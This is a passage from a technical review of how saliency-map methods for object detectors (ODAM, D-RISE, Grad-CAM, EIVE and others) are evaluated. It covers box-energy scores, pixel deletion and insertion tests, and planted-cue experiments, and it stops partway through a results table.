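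Zhao and Chan's user study avoids this ambiguity. Participants saw a map for a CrowdHuman picture, drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. There were 150 maps per method, shared among ten people. A marker who didn't know which method had produced each map judged the boxes. The share of correct boxes was 94.0% with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM, and average confidence was 4.6, 2.4 and 1.7 respectively. With ODAM, participants did well even on maps with a high discrimination index.

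Participants using D-RISE's maps found the right person in 61% of cases, even though in the pointing game on the same dataset the map's peak fell inside the right box only 1.5% of the time. Zhao and Chan attribute D-RISE's low scores to CrowdHuman having a single category, which makes class probabilities less useful for weighting the masks. That doesn't explain why people could use the maps. The pictures in the study may have been easier, or participants may have relied on more than the peak.

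The study is good evidence that people can tell which person an ODAM map belongs to. They could probably have done as well with an edge map cropped to the predicted box, so the study doesn't show why the detector found that person.

### Why ODAM scores lower on transformer detectors

Other researchers have since run ODAM on different detectors. Yamauchi used Faster R-CNN, and Xiang and colleagues used five DETR-type detectors to compare ODAM with EIVE, their attention-based method. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) used Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that finds objects from a text description. The table gives the energy inside the box on COCO, starting with Zhao and Chan's own result.

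| Detector | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM | EIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 20.7% | 17.4% | 73.1% | – |
| Faster R-CNN | 12.7% | 11.9% | 73.7% | – |
| DETR | 10.8% | 9.4% | 25.7% | 77.4% |
| Conditional DETR | 13.3% | 11.6% | 35.0% | 79.5% |
| DAB-DETR | 14.5% | 11.4% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Deformable DETR | 13.3% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 91.6% |
| DINO | 13.8% | 11.1% | 34.7% | 75.9% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.6% | 18.5% | 20.3% | – |

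The choice of detections could explain part of the drop. Xiang and colleagues accepted an IoU above 0.5, while Zhao and Chan required 0.9, and the looser rule probably admits more small objects. Such choices can affect the scores a lot. When Zhao and Chan explained only the highest-scoring prediction in each PASCAL VOC picture, with Faster R-CNN, ODAM's energy was 98.9% and even Grad-CAM's reached 63.2%.

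D-RISE can serve as a rough control for object size, because its maps are so flat that their energy mostly reflects how much of the picture the boxes cover. It also doesn't depend on the choice of layer. D-RISE scored about the same in Yamauchi's tests (11.9%) as in those of Xiang and colleagues (9.4% to 11.6%), but ODAM scored 73.7% in Yamauchi's and no more than 35.0% in Xiang's. Smaller objects are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for ODAM's lower scores in Xiang's tests.

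Energy scores from different datasets shouldn't be compared directly. In the same comparison, with DETR on the Cityscapes street scenes, ODAM's energy was only 12.2%, but that was about 12 times D-RISE's 1.0%. On COCO, ODAM's score was less than 3 times D-RISE's.

The choice of layer probably matters more. Xiang and colleagues took ODAM's maps from the last stage of the backbone, where each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. If an object fills exactly one cell and only that cell is bright, the usual linear enlargement spreads the brightness into neighbouring cells and leaves 56% of it inside the box. On a grid with 8-pixel cells, the same object covers 4 by 4 cells, and an equally good map would keep 88% inside. In Deformable DETR and DINO, information also reaches the decoder from finer feature maps, and a gradient taken at the last stage misses that route.

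The detector matters too. If an encoder lies between that layer and the output, the gradient of one detection's score can spread over the entire picture. As the locality argument predicts, the scores in the table are high for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, whose architectures largely confine the gradient, and lower where the architecture doesn't.

A rough calculation suggests how high an untrained detector might score. FCOS's head is as deep as RetinaNet's. If the typical size of the gradient at a cell is proportional to the square root of the number of paths reaching it, a head with random weights places about 74% of the total gradient size inside a centred object of 7 by 7 cells, and 47% inside one of 5 by 5. The match between 74% and ODAM's 73.1% is a coincidence, since real maps also depend on the activations and the smoothing. Still, ODAM's score on FCOS could come largely from the architecture.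 Computing ODAM at FCOS's backbone and at DETR's encoder output, with trained and random weights, would help separate the explanations.

*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* suggests a further reason that applies to Grounding DINO. The model mixes text with image features, so its gradient reflects both and is less useful for explaining the image alone. On this model, the peak of ODAM's map fell inside the box in only 54.3% of cases, compared with 95.0% for D-RISE.

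ODAM's maps could be correct despite EIVE's high scores, because the two methods describe different layers. EIVE shows which encoder positions a query reads after the encoder has mixed information between positions, while ODAM's maps in this comparison show the influence of features before the mixing. If the encoder moved information from the ski poles to the position of the skis, EIVE's map could be bright on the skis and ODAM's on the poles, and both could be correct for their own layer. On DINO, ODAM's peak also fell inside the box more often, in 81.9% of cases compared with 72.6% for EIVE's.

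Part of EIVE's energy score comes from the way it combines layers. On Deformable DETR, the geometric mean of the layers scored 80.6% and the full formula 91.6%, with the same attention weights and almost the same pointing game score. One possible reason is the small constant under the formula's square root. Each layer's map sums to 1 across roughly a million pixels, so typical products under the root are about $10^{-12}$. If the constant is much larger than these products, the root is almost linear, and the stretched map is proportional to the product of the two means. This is similar to squaring the map, which raises the energy score without changing the order of the pixels.

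### A box marks the object, not the evidence

All these scores treat the human-drawn box as the correct answer, so a map that correctly shows reliance on context loses points. In one of Zhao and Chan's pictures, the detector wrongly found a motorcycle on a person fixing a wheel. ODAM's map suggested the detector had combined features from two motorcycles parked nearby. If the map is right, most of its brightness belongs outside the predicted box.

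Researchers sometimes raise this objection when their own method scores poorly. On rare categories from the LVIS dataset, the method proposed in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* had less energy inside the box than ODAM (17.9% against 20.5%). The paper attributes this to Grounding DINO having had little training on these categories, so that it may respond to regions other than the object. That is plausible, but the same explanation applies equally to the methods that score lower on common categories.

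Training can also raise the score directly. Odam-Train increased ODAM's energy on COCO from 73.1% to 79.6%, but made the maps somewhat less faithful in pixel tests. When Xiang and colleagues trained Deformable DETR to keep its attention near the labelled boxes, EIVE's energy rose from 79.5% to 93.8%.

Defenders of the scores reply that the scores measure something other than faithfulness. Zhao, Hsiao and Chan name object specification and object discrimination as separate tasks in the title of the ODAM paper's journal version, *Gradient-Based Instance-Specific Visual Explanations for Object Specification and Object Discrimination*. If the question is which object the detector found, the object's box is the right standard. Zhao and Chan accept that a map can improve by this standard while becoming less faithful.

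This reply is sound as long as nobody uses a high energy score to argue that a map is faithful. Another common precaution, scoring only correct detections, is less convincing. A detector is more likely to have relied on the object when its detection is correct, but it can find skis correctly and still depend on the poles. This precaution also leaves out the errors, which people most often want to explain.

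The pixel-removal test that Xia and colleagues used for their difference maps doesn't use the box, because it records the detector's own scores for the target and the other objects. With ODAM's maps, the target's score fell much further than the others. With Grad-CAM's maps, the target's score stayed at 94.9 out of 100 and the others fell to 89.5, so the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest mattered more to the wrong objects. The removed pixels can lie anywhere in the picture, so a map can score well for highlighting context that affected only the target. But the test would still penalise a map that correctly showed evidence shared by two objects.

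## Removing and restoring pixels

If a map correctly shows what a detection depended on, hiding the pixels it marks as brightest should damage the detection more than hiding other pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the picture in order from brightest to darkest on the map and records how the detector's output falls. Insertion starts with an empty picture and restores pixels in the same order. Both tests use the trained detector unchanged, and neither assumes that the evidence lies inside a human-drawn box.

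### From a curve to one number

Suppose a detector gives a dog a score of 0.9, and a tester removes a quarter of the pixels at each step. The score goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and finally 0. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is

$$\frac14\left(\frac{0.9}{2}+0.5+0.2+0.1+\frac{0}{2}\right)=0.3125$$

Dividing by the original score gives about 35%. A small area is good for deletion because the score fell early, while a large area is good for insertion because the score recovered early.

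The map affects both areas only through its ranking of the pixels, so squaring a map or adding a constant to it changes its energy score but neither area. If the tester fills removed pixels the same way in both tests, removing the brightest pixels first produces the same pictures as restoring the dimmest first. A map's deletion area therefore equals the insertion area of the same map with its ranking reversed.

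Deletion and insertion can still favour different maps. Take the earlier detector that recognises a person by the head or the feet, with a small contribution from a bag:

$$y=4\min(a_{\text{head}}+a_{\text{feet}},\,1)+0.5\,a_{\text{bag}}$$

The score is 4.5 when all three features are present. The table gives the areas for three orders of removing or restoring the features one at a time.

| Order in the map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
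|---|---|---|
| Head, feet, bag | 2.42 | 3.42 |
| Head, bag, feet | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Bag, head, feet | 3.42 | 2.42 |

The first order does best on deletion, because the score collapses only when both the head and the feet are gone. The second does best on insertion, because the feet add nothing once the head is back, but this order is the worst of the three on deletion. A method can therefore do best on one test and badly on the other even when the measurements are correct. The gradient at this point is zero for the head and the feet, so a gradient map ranks the bag first and does badly on insertion.

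### Which output to follow

When testing a classifier, the tester follows one class score throughout. A detector may move the box, change its label or drop it when the picture is altered, so the tester needs a rule for identifying the same detection again.

Petsiuk and colleagues compare the original detection $d_t$ with every candidate box $d_j$ that the detector proposes for the altered picture, and follow the best match:

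$$\max_j\ \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

$L$ is a box, $P$ is its list of class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the candidate's objectness score, which is omitted for detectors that don't compute one. A candidate with an IoU of 0.9, a class similarity of 0.8 and an objectness of 0.5 scores 0.36. Another with 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9 scores 0.51, so the tester follows the second, even though its box fits less well.

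This rule can reward a map for leaking onto a neighbour in a crowd. Suppose two people's boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.5. Once the first person's pixels are gone, the second person's box still gives a similarity of about 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the map leaks onto the second person, the test removes that person's pixels next and the curve drops to zero, whereas with a map confined to the first person, the test removes background next and the curve stays at 0.45.

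Zhao and Chan plot the predicted confidence score as a percentage of its original value, so their curve doesn't show whether the box has moved. Xiang and colleagues draw one curve for class confidence and another for the IoU between the predicted and human-drawn boxes, which at least shows the two effects separately.

Areas are only meaningfully comparable within one set-up, because different papers don't use a common scale. If a score falls linearly to zero as the first 20% of the pixels are removed, its area is 0.1 over the full range but 0.75 over the first 10% of the pixels.

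### D-RISE builds its map from hidden pixels

D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, also works by hiding parts of the picture. It needs no gradients or access to the detector's weights. The procedure starts with a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which each cell is visible with probability 0.5. Software enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture and crops it at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. The detector then runs on the masked picture, and the similarity formula above gives the mask a weight $w_i$. After 5,000 masks $M_i$, the map is the weighted sum

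$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iM_i$$

A region is bright if the detection tended to survive when that region was visible. For binary masks, the average of $w_iM_i$ at position $x$ approaches $p\,\mathbb{E}[w\mid M(x)=1]$, where $p$ is the probability that a cell is visible. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the detection has weight 1 when cell 1 is visible and 0 otherwise. Cell 1 then gets 0.5 and every irrelevant cell gets 0.25. This glow on irrelevant cells gives D-RISE its low energy scores. Because the glow is uniform, it doesn't affect the order of the pixels, so D-RISE can still do well on deletion and insertion.

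Because the masks are random, irrelevant cells vary in brightness, which makes the map look speckled. In this simple case, the variation is about 2% with 5,000 masks and 3% with 2,000. Finer grids need more masks for the same quality.

The target can also be a box that the detector did not produce. Petsiuk and colleagues computed a map for a backpack that the detector had missed. The map was bright on the straps, which suggests that the network had responded to them but lost the object at a later stage. They also subtracted maps to study errors. When a box around an umbrella was too large, the difference between the maps for the predicted and correct boxes highlighted the handle. In another picture, they used the same kind of comparison to trace the confusion of a television with a microwave to the surroundings.

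D-RISE makes its map much as the deletion and insertion test scores it, by hiding parts of the picture and recording what happens to the detection. In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison, the test's curves even plot the same formula that D-RISE uses to weight its masks. That formula includes the box and the objectness as well as the class probability, while the gradient methods in the comparison explain only the class probability. This doesn't make D-RISE's map wrong, since hiding parts of the picture is a reasonable way to learn what happens when they disappear. But a narrow win for D-RISE on this test is weak evidence that it describes the detector's computation better.

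### Results on convolutional detectors

Across all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation pictures, the deletion area was 0.0440 for D-RISE, 0.0464 for a plain gradient map and 0.0762 for Grad-CAM. If the similarity fell in a straight line from 1, it would reach zero with 8.8% of the pixels gone for D-RISE and 9.3% for the gradient. The near tie between D-RISE and the gradient is surprising because Petsiuk and colleagues consider gradient maps unusable for explaining a particular detection. A gradient map marks many scattered pixels, and replacing them puts dots all over the picture, which may ruin the detection without having much to do with the object. Insertion separated the methods more clearly, with 0.5622 for D-RISE, 0.4561 for the gradient and 0.4050 for Grad-CAM.

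Zhao and Chan tested ODAM on FCOS with COCO images, replacing removed pixels with random values. They also compared it with BBAM, a slower method that optimises a sparse mask for each prediction, on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC images. The reported values are percentages.

| Map | FCOS, deletion | FCOS, insertion | Faster R-CNN, deletion | Faster R-CNN, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
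| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | – | – |
| BBAM | – | – | 27.5 | 48.7 |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| ODAM after Odam-Train | 74.45 | 46.66 | – | – |

ODAM scores far better than Grad-CAM, as expected, because Grad-CAM's brightest pixels often lie on other objects. It beats D-RISE by 7 points on insertion but only 0.67 on deletion. The table gives no confidence intervals, so the deletion result is best read as a tie. The pattern with BBAM is similar. BBAM's maps are sparser, and for a horse they marked only the ears and mouth, while ODAM marked most of the head's features. Removing a few key areas may be enough to break a detection, but restoring only those areas doesn't bring it back as quickly.

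### The re-run on transformer detectors

Xiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 while testing EIVE. Each cell of the table gives ODAM's area on COCO first and D-RISE's second.

| Detector | Deletion, class | Deletion, box | Insertion, class | Insertion, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.7677 / 0.7731 | 0.7495 / 0.7336 | 0.1777 / 0.1771 | 0.1961 / 0.1962 |
| Conditional DETR | 0.2900 / 0.2938 | 0.1163 / 0.1162 | 0.1704 / 0.1571 | 0.0727 / 0.0687 |
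| DAB-DETR | 0.1743 / 0.1728 | 0.0814 / 0.0805 | 0.0449 / 0.0460 | 0.0210 / 0.0237 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.3321 / 0.3195 | 0.1810 / 0.1639 | 0.2725 / 0.2699 | 0.2865 / 0.2749 |
| DINO | 0.3248 / 0.3192 | 0.1788 / 0.1657 | 0.2780 / 0.2464 | 0.3777 / 0.3269 |

ODAM leads in 9 of the 20 comparisons and D-RISE in 11, often by less than 0.01. The leader varies with both the metric and the dataset. ODAM leads in 7 of the 10 insertion results, and D-RISE leads in 8 of the 10 deletion results. On ExDark, a dataset of photographs taken in low light, D-RISE leads in all eight comparisons on DETR and Deformable DETR. On the Cityscapes street scenes, ODAM leads in five of eight.

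EIVE had the best insertion area in 8 of the 10 COCO results, but the best deletion area in only 3. Xiang and colleagues suggest that methods based on hiding pixels do well on deletion because their maps cover broader regions, so more evidence disappears at once. This explanation is incomplete because every method has removed the same number of pixels at each step. A broad map can only help by putting the pixels in a better order, for example by including a second source of evidence that a compact map ranks low. The compact map would then be missing evidence that the detector could use.

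On some detectors, all the maps score about the same on this test. For DAB-DETR, the class-deletion areas of all six methods, including Grad-CAM, fall between 0.1728 and 0.1956. The detection seems to fail early whichever pixels are removed first.

The set-ups differ from those of the earlier papers in several ways:

| | YOLOv3 | FCOS | Transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output followed | Similarity of box, class and objectness | Confidence score | Class confidence and box overlap, separately |
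| Detections tested | All | IoU above 0.9 | Correct class, with confidence and IoU above 0.5 |
| Layer used for ODAM | – | Output of the feature pyramid | Last stage of the backbone |
| Masks for D-RISE | 5,000 in most experiments | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The coarser layer could explain why ODAM lost its lead, and it may also explain ODAM's lower energy scores on these detectors. The mask count can't explain the lost lead, because using fewer masks should hurt D-RISE.

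### Hiding pixels for six cameras at once

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested image-wide maps instead of maps for single objects. They hid the same share of pixels in each of the six camera images, filled the gaps with the image's mean, and recomputed the nuScenes Detection Score, which summarises the detector's performance on the whole validation set. They also ran the test with the least important pixels removed first, expecting the score to fall slowly. With the same fill, this second test produces the same images as insertion, but in reverse order.

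All five methods beat a map of random numbers, both when pixels are removed and when they are restored. The comparisons on YOLOv3, FCOS and the DETR family lack this useful control.

Using every decoder layer seems to help less on DETR than it did on SpatialDETR in the camera study. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of EIVE, using all six layers instead of only the last improved class insertion only from 0.2238 to 0.2287 and class deletion from 0.7399 to 0.7295. With two layers, both scores were slightly worse than with one. SpatialDETR has no encoder, which may make its individual decoder layers less complete.

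### How long the maps take

The published times for the same method differ by a factor of about a hundred, mainly because the papers count different things.

| Detector | ODAM | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | – | 70 seconds per picture |
| FCOS | 2 milliseconds per detection | About 3 minutes per picture |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.21 seconds per detection, including running the detector | 170 seconds per picture |
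| Five transformer detectors, COCO | 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object | 18 to 56 seconds per object |
| DETR and Deformable DETR, Cityscapes | 0.45 to 0.54 seconds per object | 7 to 16 seconds per object |

Zhao and Chan report 2 milliseconds to generate one explanation on FCOS, where the gradient passes back through only the detection head. The figure of 0.21 seconds comes from their comparison with BBAM, which took 81 seconds on the same graphics card. Xiang and colleagues' timings exclude the ordinary detection run but include every extra operation, and their gradients pass back through the whole transformer. On DETR, Grad-CAM took 0.166 seconds and ODAM 0.175. Any gradient method at that layer would therefore need most of the time ODAM takes.

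D-RISE's time per object also depends on the number of objects, because one set of masked runs serves every detection in the picture. It therefore takes less time per object on crowded Cityscapes scenes than on COCO, although the Cityscapes pictures are larger. ODAM needs a separate gradient for each detection. At 0.2 seconds each, 50 detections would take 10 seconds, which is still faster than D-RISE but no longer hundreds of times faster. Even so, ODAM can accompany a detector in everyday use, while D-RISE is better suited to studying selected pictures.

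### When better-placed maps do worse

Odam-Train, a training scheme that separates the maps of different objects, raised the share of brightness inside the object's box but worsened deletion on FCOS from 72.68 to 74.45 and insertion from 50.33 to 46.66. As a result, ODAM lost about half of its insertion lead over D-RISE and fell behind D-RISE on deletion. Zhao and Chan write that the maps still beat earlier methods on their measure of overlap with the object's outline, but their table gives 0.143 for Odam-Train and 0.157 for D-RISE.

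They attribute the loss to missing context. The difference maps of Xia, Zhao and Chan also lowered the insertion score for the target. These maps are better evidence for this trade-off because only the map changed, not the detector.

Results from Xiang and colleagues' training scheme seem to suggest the opposite. Penalising attention far from the labelled box raised class insertion from 0.1758 to 0.2244 for DAB-DETR and from 0.3270 to 0.3571 for Deformable DETR, at the larger of two image sizes. But the retrained detectors may depend less on context. A detector that can recognise an object without its surroundings will recover faster during insertion with any map that restores the object's pixels first, even a dot in the middle of the box. Testing such a dot on both versions of the detector would show how much of the gain is due to the maps. The published comparison also omits deletion, on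 which EIVE was weaker.

### Altered pictures are unlike real ones

A picture with a third of its pixels replaced by noise is unlike anything in the training data. If the score drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar noise. The result depends on what replaces the pixels. Black patches create new edges, blurring leaves colours in place, and an object-shaped hole still shows the object's silhouette, from which a detector might recognise a person.

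In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Tomsett and colleagues found that the results of tests of this kind depend considerably on details of the calculation, and that the tests can be statistically unreliable for individual maps. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues cite this work in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) as a reason to distrust published rankings of saliency methods.

One remedy, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 as ROAR (remove and retrain), is to retrain the model on altered pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. They remove the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest in every training and test picture, train a new classifier, and measure how much accuracy it loses. However, the new classifier can learn to use other evidence. In the example with the head and the feet, a map that correctly marks the head would look worthless if the retrained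 model did just as well with the feet. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is left in the data rather than what the original model used. For object-specific maps, it would also require altering the picture separately for each object and training a new detector for each saliency method.

Rong and colleagues' ROAD (2022) avoids retraining the model, so it looks like the more practical choice for detectors. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gap less conspicuous and hides the shape of the removed region. For large regions, though, the average has to come from distant pixels, and the resulting smooth patch may still look unusual to the detector.

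Kuturin and colleagues tested maps for a classifier that separates AI-generated photographs from real ones, and found that the choice of fill can change the result. For one version of the classifier, filling hidden regions with the average colour instead of a blur changed whether a whole family of methods did better or worse than a random map. The blur may also have favoured particular methods in their main results, because occlusion, one of the leaders, blurs regions to build its map. D-RISE's masks similarly resemble the deletion test.

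### Saturated scores can reverse a ranking

A very confident detection can lose much of its evidence before its probability visibly changes. Suppose three regions contribute 5, 1 and 8 to a raw score of 10, and removing all of them leaves −4. Map A ranks them for removal in the order 5, 1, 8, and map B in the order 1, 8, 5.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, raw score | 10 | 5 | 4 | −4 | 4.00 |
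| Map B, raw score | 10 | 9 | 1 | −4 | 4.33 |
| Map A, probability | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.83 |
| Map B, probability | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.018 | 0.75 |

Map A does better if the curve plots the raw score, but map B does better if it plots the probability. Map A's first step lowers the raw score by five points, but the probability only falls from 1.000 to 0.993. The tests by Zhao and Chan and by Xiang and colleagues both use confidence scores, so their close results between ODAM and D-RISE could change if they used raw scores.

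Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, raises this problem for classifiers that detect manipulated faces, and replaces the deletion curve with a measure that ranks regions. Ranking helps because the sigmoid preserves order. In the example, removing only the third region lowers both the raw score and the probability more than removing only the first. However, a measure that hides one region at a time would miss the head and the feet when either alone is enough for the detection.

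With this measure, Biswas found that Grad-CAM was more faithful for the types of manipulation the classifier recognised better, with a correlation of 0.94. Kuturin and colleagues saw a similar pattern. One version of their classifier called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map did measurably better than a random one on those photographs. Most of the same maps did beat a random one when they used a better version of the classifier. If the output barely responds to the picture, the order in which pixels are removed makes little difference.

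Both studies are about classifiers, but the lesson probably applies to detectors too. The tests of ODAM on FCOS and of EIVE used only well-placed or correct detections, so their rankings may not hold for false or uncertain ones.

### Maps that ignore the model

A deletion score means little unless it is compared with the score of a map that ignores the model. Kuturin and colleagues compare every method with three such maps, made of random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture, and the picture's edges. For every map, they remove patches of the same shape and use the same fill, so that a map of scattered dots has no advantage over a smooth one. For each picture, they compute the average drop in the model's score as patches are removed, then subtract the average drop for the random map. The table shows some of the results for the better classifier, with an asterisk where the 95% interval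 includes zero.

| Map | 200 edited photographs | 60 fully generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 |
| Raw attention | +0.065 | −0.032* |
| Grad-CAM for vision transformers | +0.006* | −0.042 |
| Edges | +0.015* | −0.037* |
| Centre | +0.037* | −0.058 |

RISE is the classifier method that D-RISE extends, and attention rollout combines attention across layers without using gradients. Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with random noise. Twelve did better than noise on the edited photographs and eight did on the generated images, but no version of Grad-CAM did better on either. They caution that an interval including zero doesn't prove a map is uninformative, and that beating the controls doesn't prove it is faithful.

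Their results also show that a map can do well on this test but poorly at localisation, and vice versa. One of their own methods beat the random map on both sets of pictures but was slightly worse than random at marking the edited area. The edge map had no clear advantage when they hid its patches, but its peak was most often inside the edited area.

They also found that their version of Chefer and colleagues' relevance method returned a map of zeros for every picture, without any warning, because the software didn't supply gradients for the attention weights. A map of zeros still produces a deletion curve, since sorting tied pixels gives some arbitrary order, so a tester has to check for empty maps separately.

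Object-specific maps need stricter controls than these. A centre blob or an edge map of the whole picture doesn't depend on which object is the target, so almost any map that covers the right object will beat it. Fairer controls would be a blob centred on the predicted box, an edge map cropped to that box, or an ODAM map computed with a random detection head and then used to remove pixels for the trained detector. The published tests on FCOS and the DETR family include none of these. ODAM's large lead over Grad-CAM could therefore come mostly from hiding the right object, and the tests don't show how much its map reveals about which parts of that object the detector used.

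## Planted cues and human judges

Pixel tests compare a map with the detector's behaviour on damaged pictures. Researchers have also judged maps by planting a cue in the training pictures and checking whether the map points to it, or by asking people which map they find most convincing.

### A coloured dot on every fire hydrant

Petsiuk and colleagues planted a cue to test D-RISE, their saliency method, which hides random parts of a picture. In every COCO picture with a fire hydrant, they drew a blue dot on the top-left corner of the hydrant's box. Stop signs got a yellow dot on the top-right corner. After 50 training passes through these pictures, their YOLOv3 detector's average precision on unmarked test pictures fell by 11% in relative terms for hydrants and by 13% for stop signs, but did not fall for other categories.

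They then put dots in random places in the test pictures. A dot far from any hydrant could make the detector report a hydrant on empty background, and D-RISE's map for that false detection was bright on the dot. In another picture, the detector found a real stop sign and also mistook a blue sign below it for one. Only the map for the false detection highlighted the yellow dot, a difference that a single map for the whole image could not have shown.

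Because the loss of precision was modest, it is less certain than it seems which map is correct. The detector still found most hydrants without a dot, so the dot was only one cue among several, and a map of a real hydrant that ignores the dot could be correct. The false detection on empty background is a clearer case because nothing else there resembled a hydrant. For the real stop sign, one would have to erase the dot and see whether the detector still finds the sign, which Petsiuk and colleagues do not report doing.

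The experiment also favours D-RISE, which works by hiding parts of the image and so will find the dot if hiding it removes the false detection. Petsiuk and colleagues show only D-RISE's maps for this detector, so we can't tell whether a gradient map would also have highlighted the dot.

Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the maps of all detected hydrants and saw a bright spot at the corner, which could alert a developer who knew nothing about the dots. But the spot appeared in the average only because the dot was always in the same place relative to the box. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar limit for methods that cluster heat maps: they can find a bias only if it is well localised and appears in similar positions. Petsiuk and colleagues found no such anomaly when they clustered the maps of detectors trained on ordinary COCO pictures.

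### A marker that works together with the object

In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024), Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto put a square marker just outside the upper-right corner of the bounding box in 70% of the training pictures, whatever the object was. They say the resulting detector relied on both the object and the marker. For a detected aeroplane, D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the marker, while SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted almost the whole box. Their method, VX-CODE, showed both cues.

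D-RISE can miss the object even when the detection is impossible without it. Suppose a detection needs the marker and at least one of ten object patches, and that D-RISE shows each patch with probability 0.5. When the marker is visible, the detection survives 99.9% of the time. When a particular object patch is visible, the detection survives only 50% of the time, because the marker is hidden in the other half. For a particular background patch, the figure is 49.95%. The object is therefore almost as dim as the background in the map.

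VX-CODE starts from a blank picture and adds patches, at each step choosing those that make the output most similar to the original detection. In the example, no single patch helps, but adding two at a time shows that the marker and one object patch are enough. The other nine object patches then add nothing, so their order in the map is arbitrary. Both D-RISE's map and VX-CODE's map describe this detector correctly, but D-RISE's shows the average effect of showing each patch, while VX-CODE's shows a small set of patches that is sufficient.

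The correct map also depends on which output is being explained. A marker that accompanies every category is little help in telling an aeroplane from a dog, but it can indicate that some object is present and where the corner of its box lies. A map of the class score should therefore differ from a map of the right side of the box. D-RISE and VX-CODE both use a similarity that combines class and box, so their maps don't separate the marker's effect on each.

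### Pasted objects in classifiers

Planted cues have been used for longer with classifiers than with detectors, and the classifier experiments include controls that the detector experiments lack. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from ten categories into scenes from ten categories, with 1,000 pictures for each combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. As in Yona and Greenfeld's later tasks, different features of the same picture are relevant to each network's task.

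Yang and Kim first checked whether each network relied on the object or the scene. Removing the object reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scene with grey had the opposite effect. A pasted dog should therefore be brighter in the object network's map than in the scene network's. If its average brightness is 0.6 in the first map and 0.2 in the second, the method gets a contrast score of 0.4. A method that draws the same outline of the dog in both maps scores zero, even if the outline looks convincing.

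They also varied how useful the dog was. When it appeared in every bamboo forest picture and in no other scene category, removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in at least seven of the ten categories, removing it had little effect. Among the saliency maps, Grad-CAM's followed this decline in the dog's importance most closely, while guided backpropagation's still showed the dog's edges. A graded test like this is more informative than a single marker because it shows whether the map's brightness follows how much the model relies on the cue.

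In a further test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it barely changed the scene network's outputs. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still made that region much brighter in over 80% of the pictures. This result is harder to interpret because nearly unchanged outputs don't prove that the network ignored the dog. The adjustment could have balanced evidence for the scene against evidence for other scenes.

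Grad-CAM's success here is weak evidence about single detections, because Yang and Kim's networks produce only one label per picture.

### Known bugs and unsuspected cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a whole background instead of an object. They put all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network on these pictures. The network labeled 97% of empty backgrounds with the matching animal, so it had clearly learned the background. They then compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct map.

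The first version spreads importance evenly over the background and gives the animal none. Compared with this version, thirteen methods had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second version weights the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. Compared with this one, all methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, including the two SmoothGrad variants. Knowing that a network uses the background does not tell us which parts it uses, and whether the two variants passed depended on which version they were compared with.

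The same study also tested a labelling bug by flipping 10% of the training labels. The map of a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a network that had learned the correct label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). A map that can reveal a background cue may still be useless for finding wrong labels.

The tester in these experiments knows what to look for, but a developer usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether maps can reveal a cue that nobody suspects, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one category of X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a classifier as biased only if adding the cue to other pictures switched the prediction to that category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10%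 of the time. Such a high rate of switching is much stronger evidence that a classifier relies on the cue than the drop in precision in the hydrant experiment.

The table shows average SSIM for the tag. The ideal map highlights the tag and nothing else.

| Comparison | X-rays, gradient | X-rays, guided backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier on tagged pictures, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
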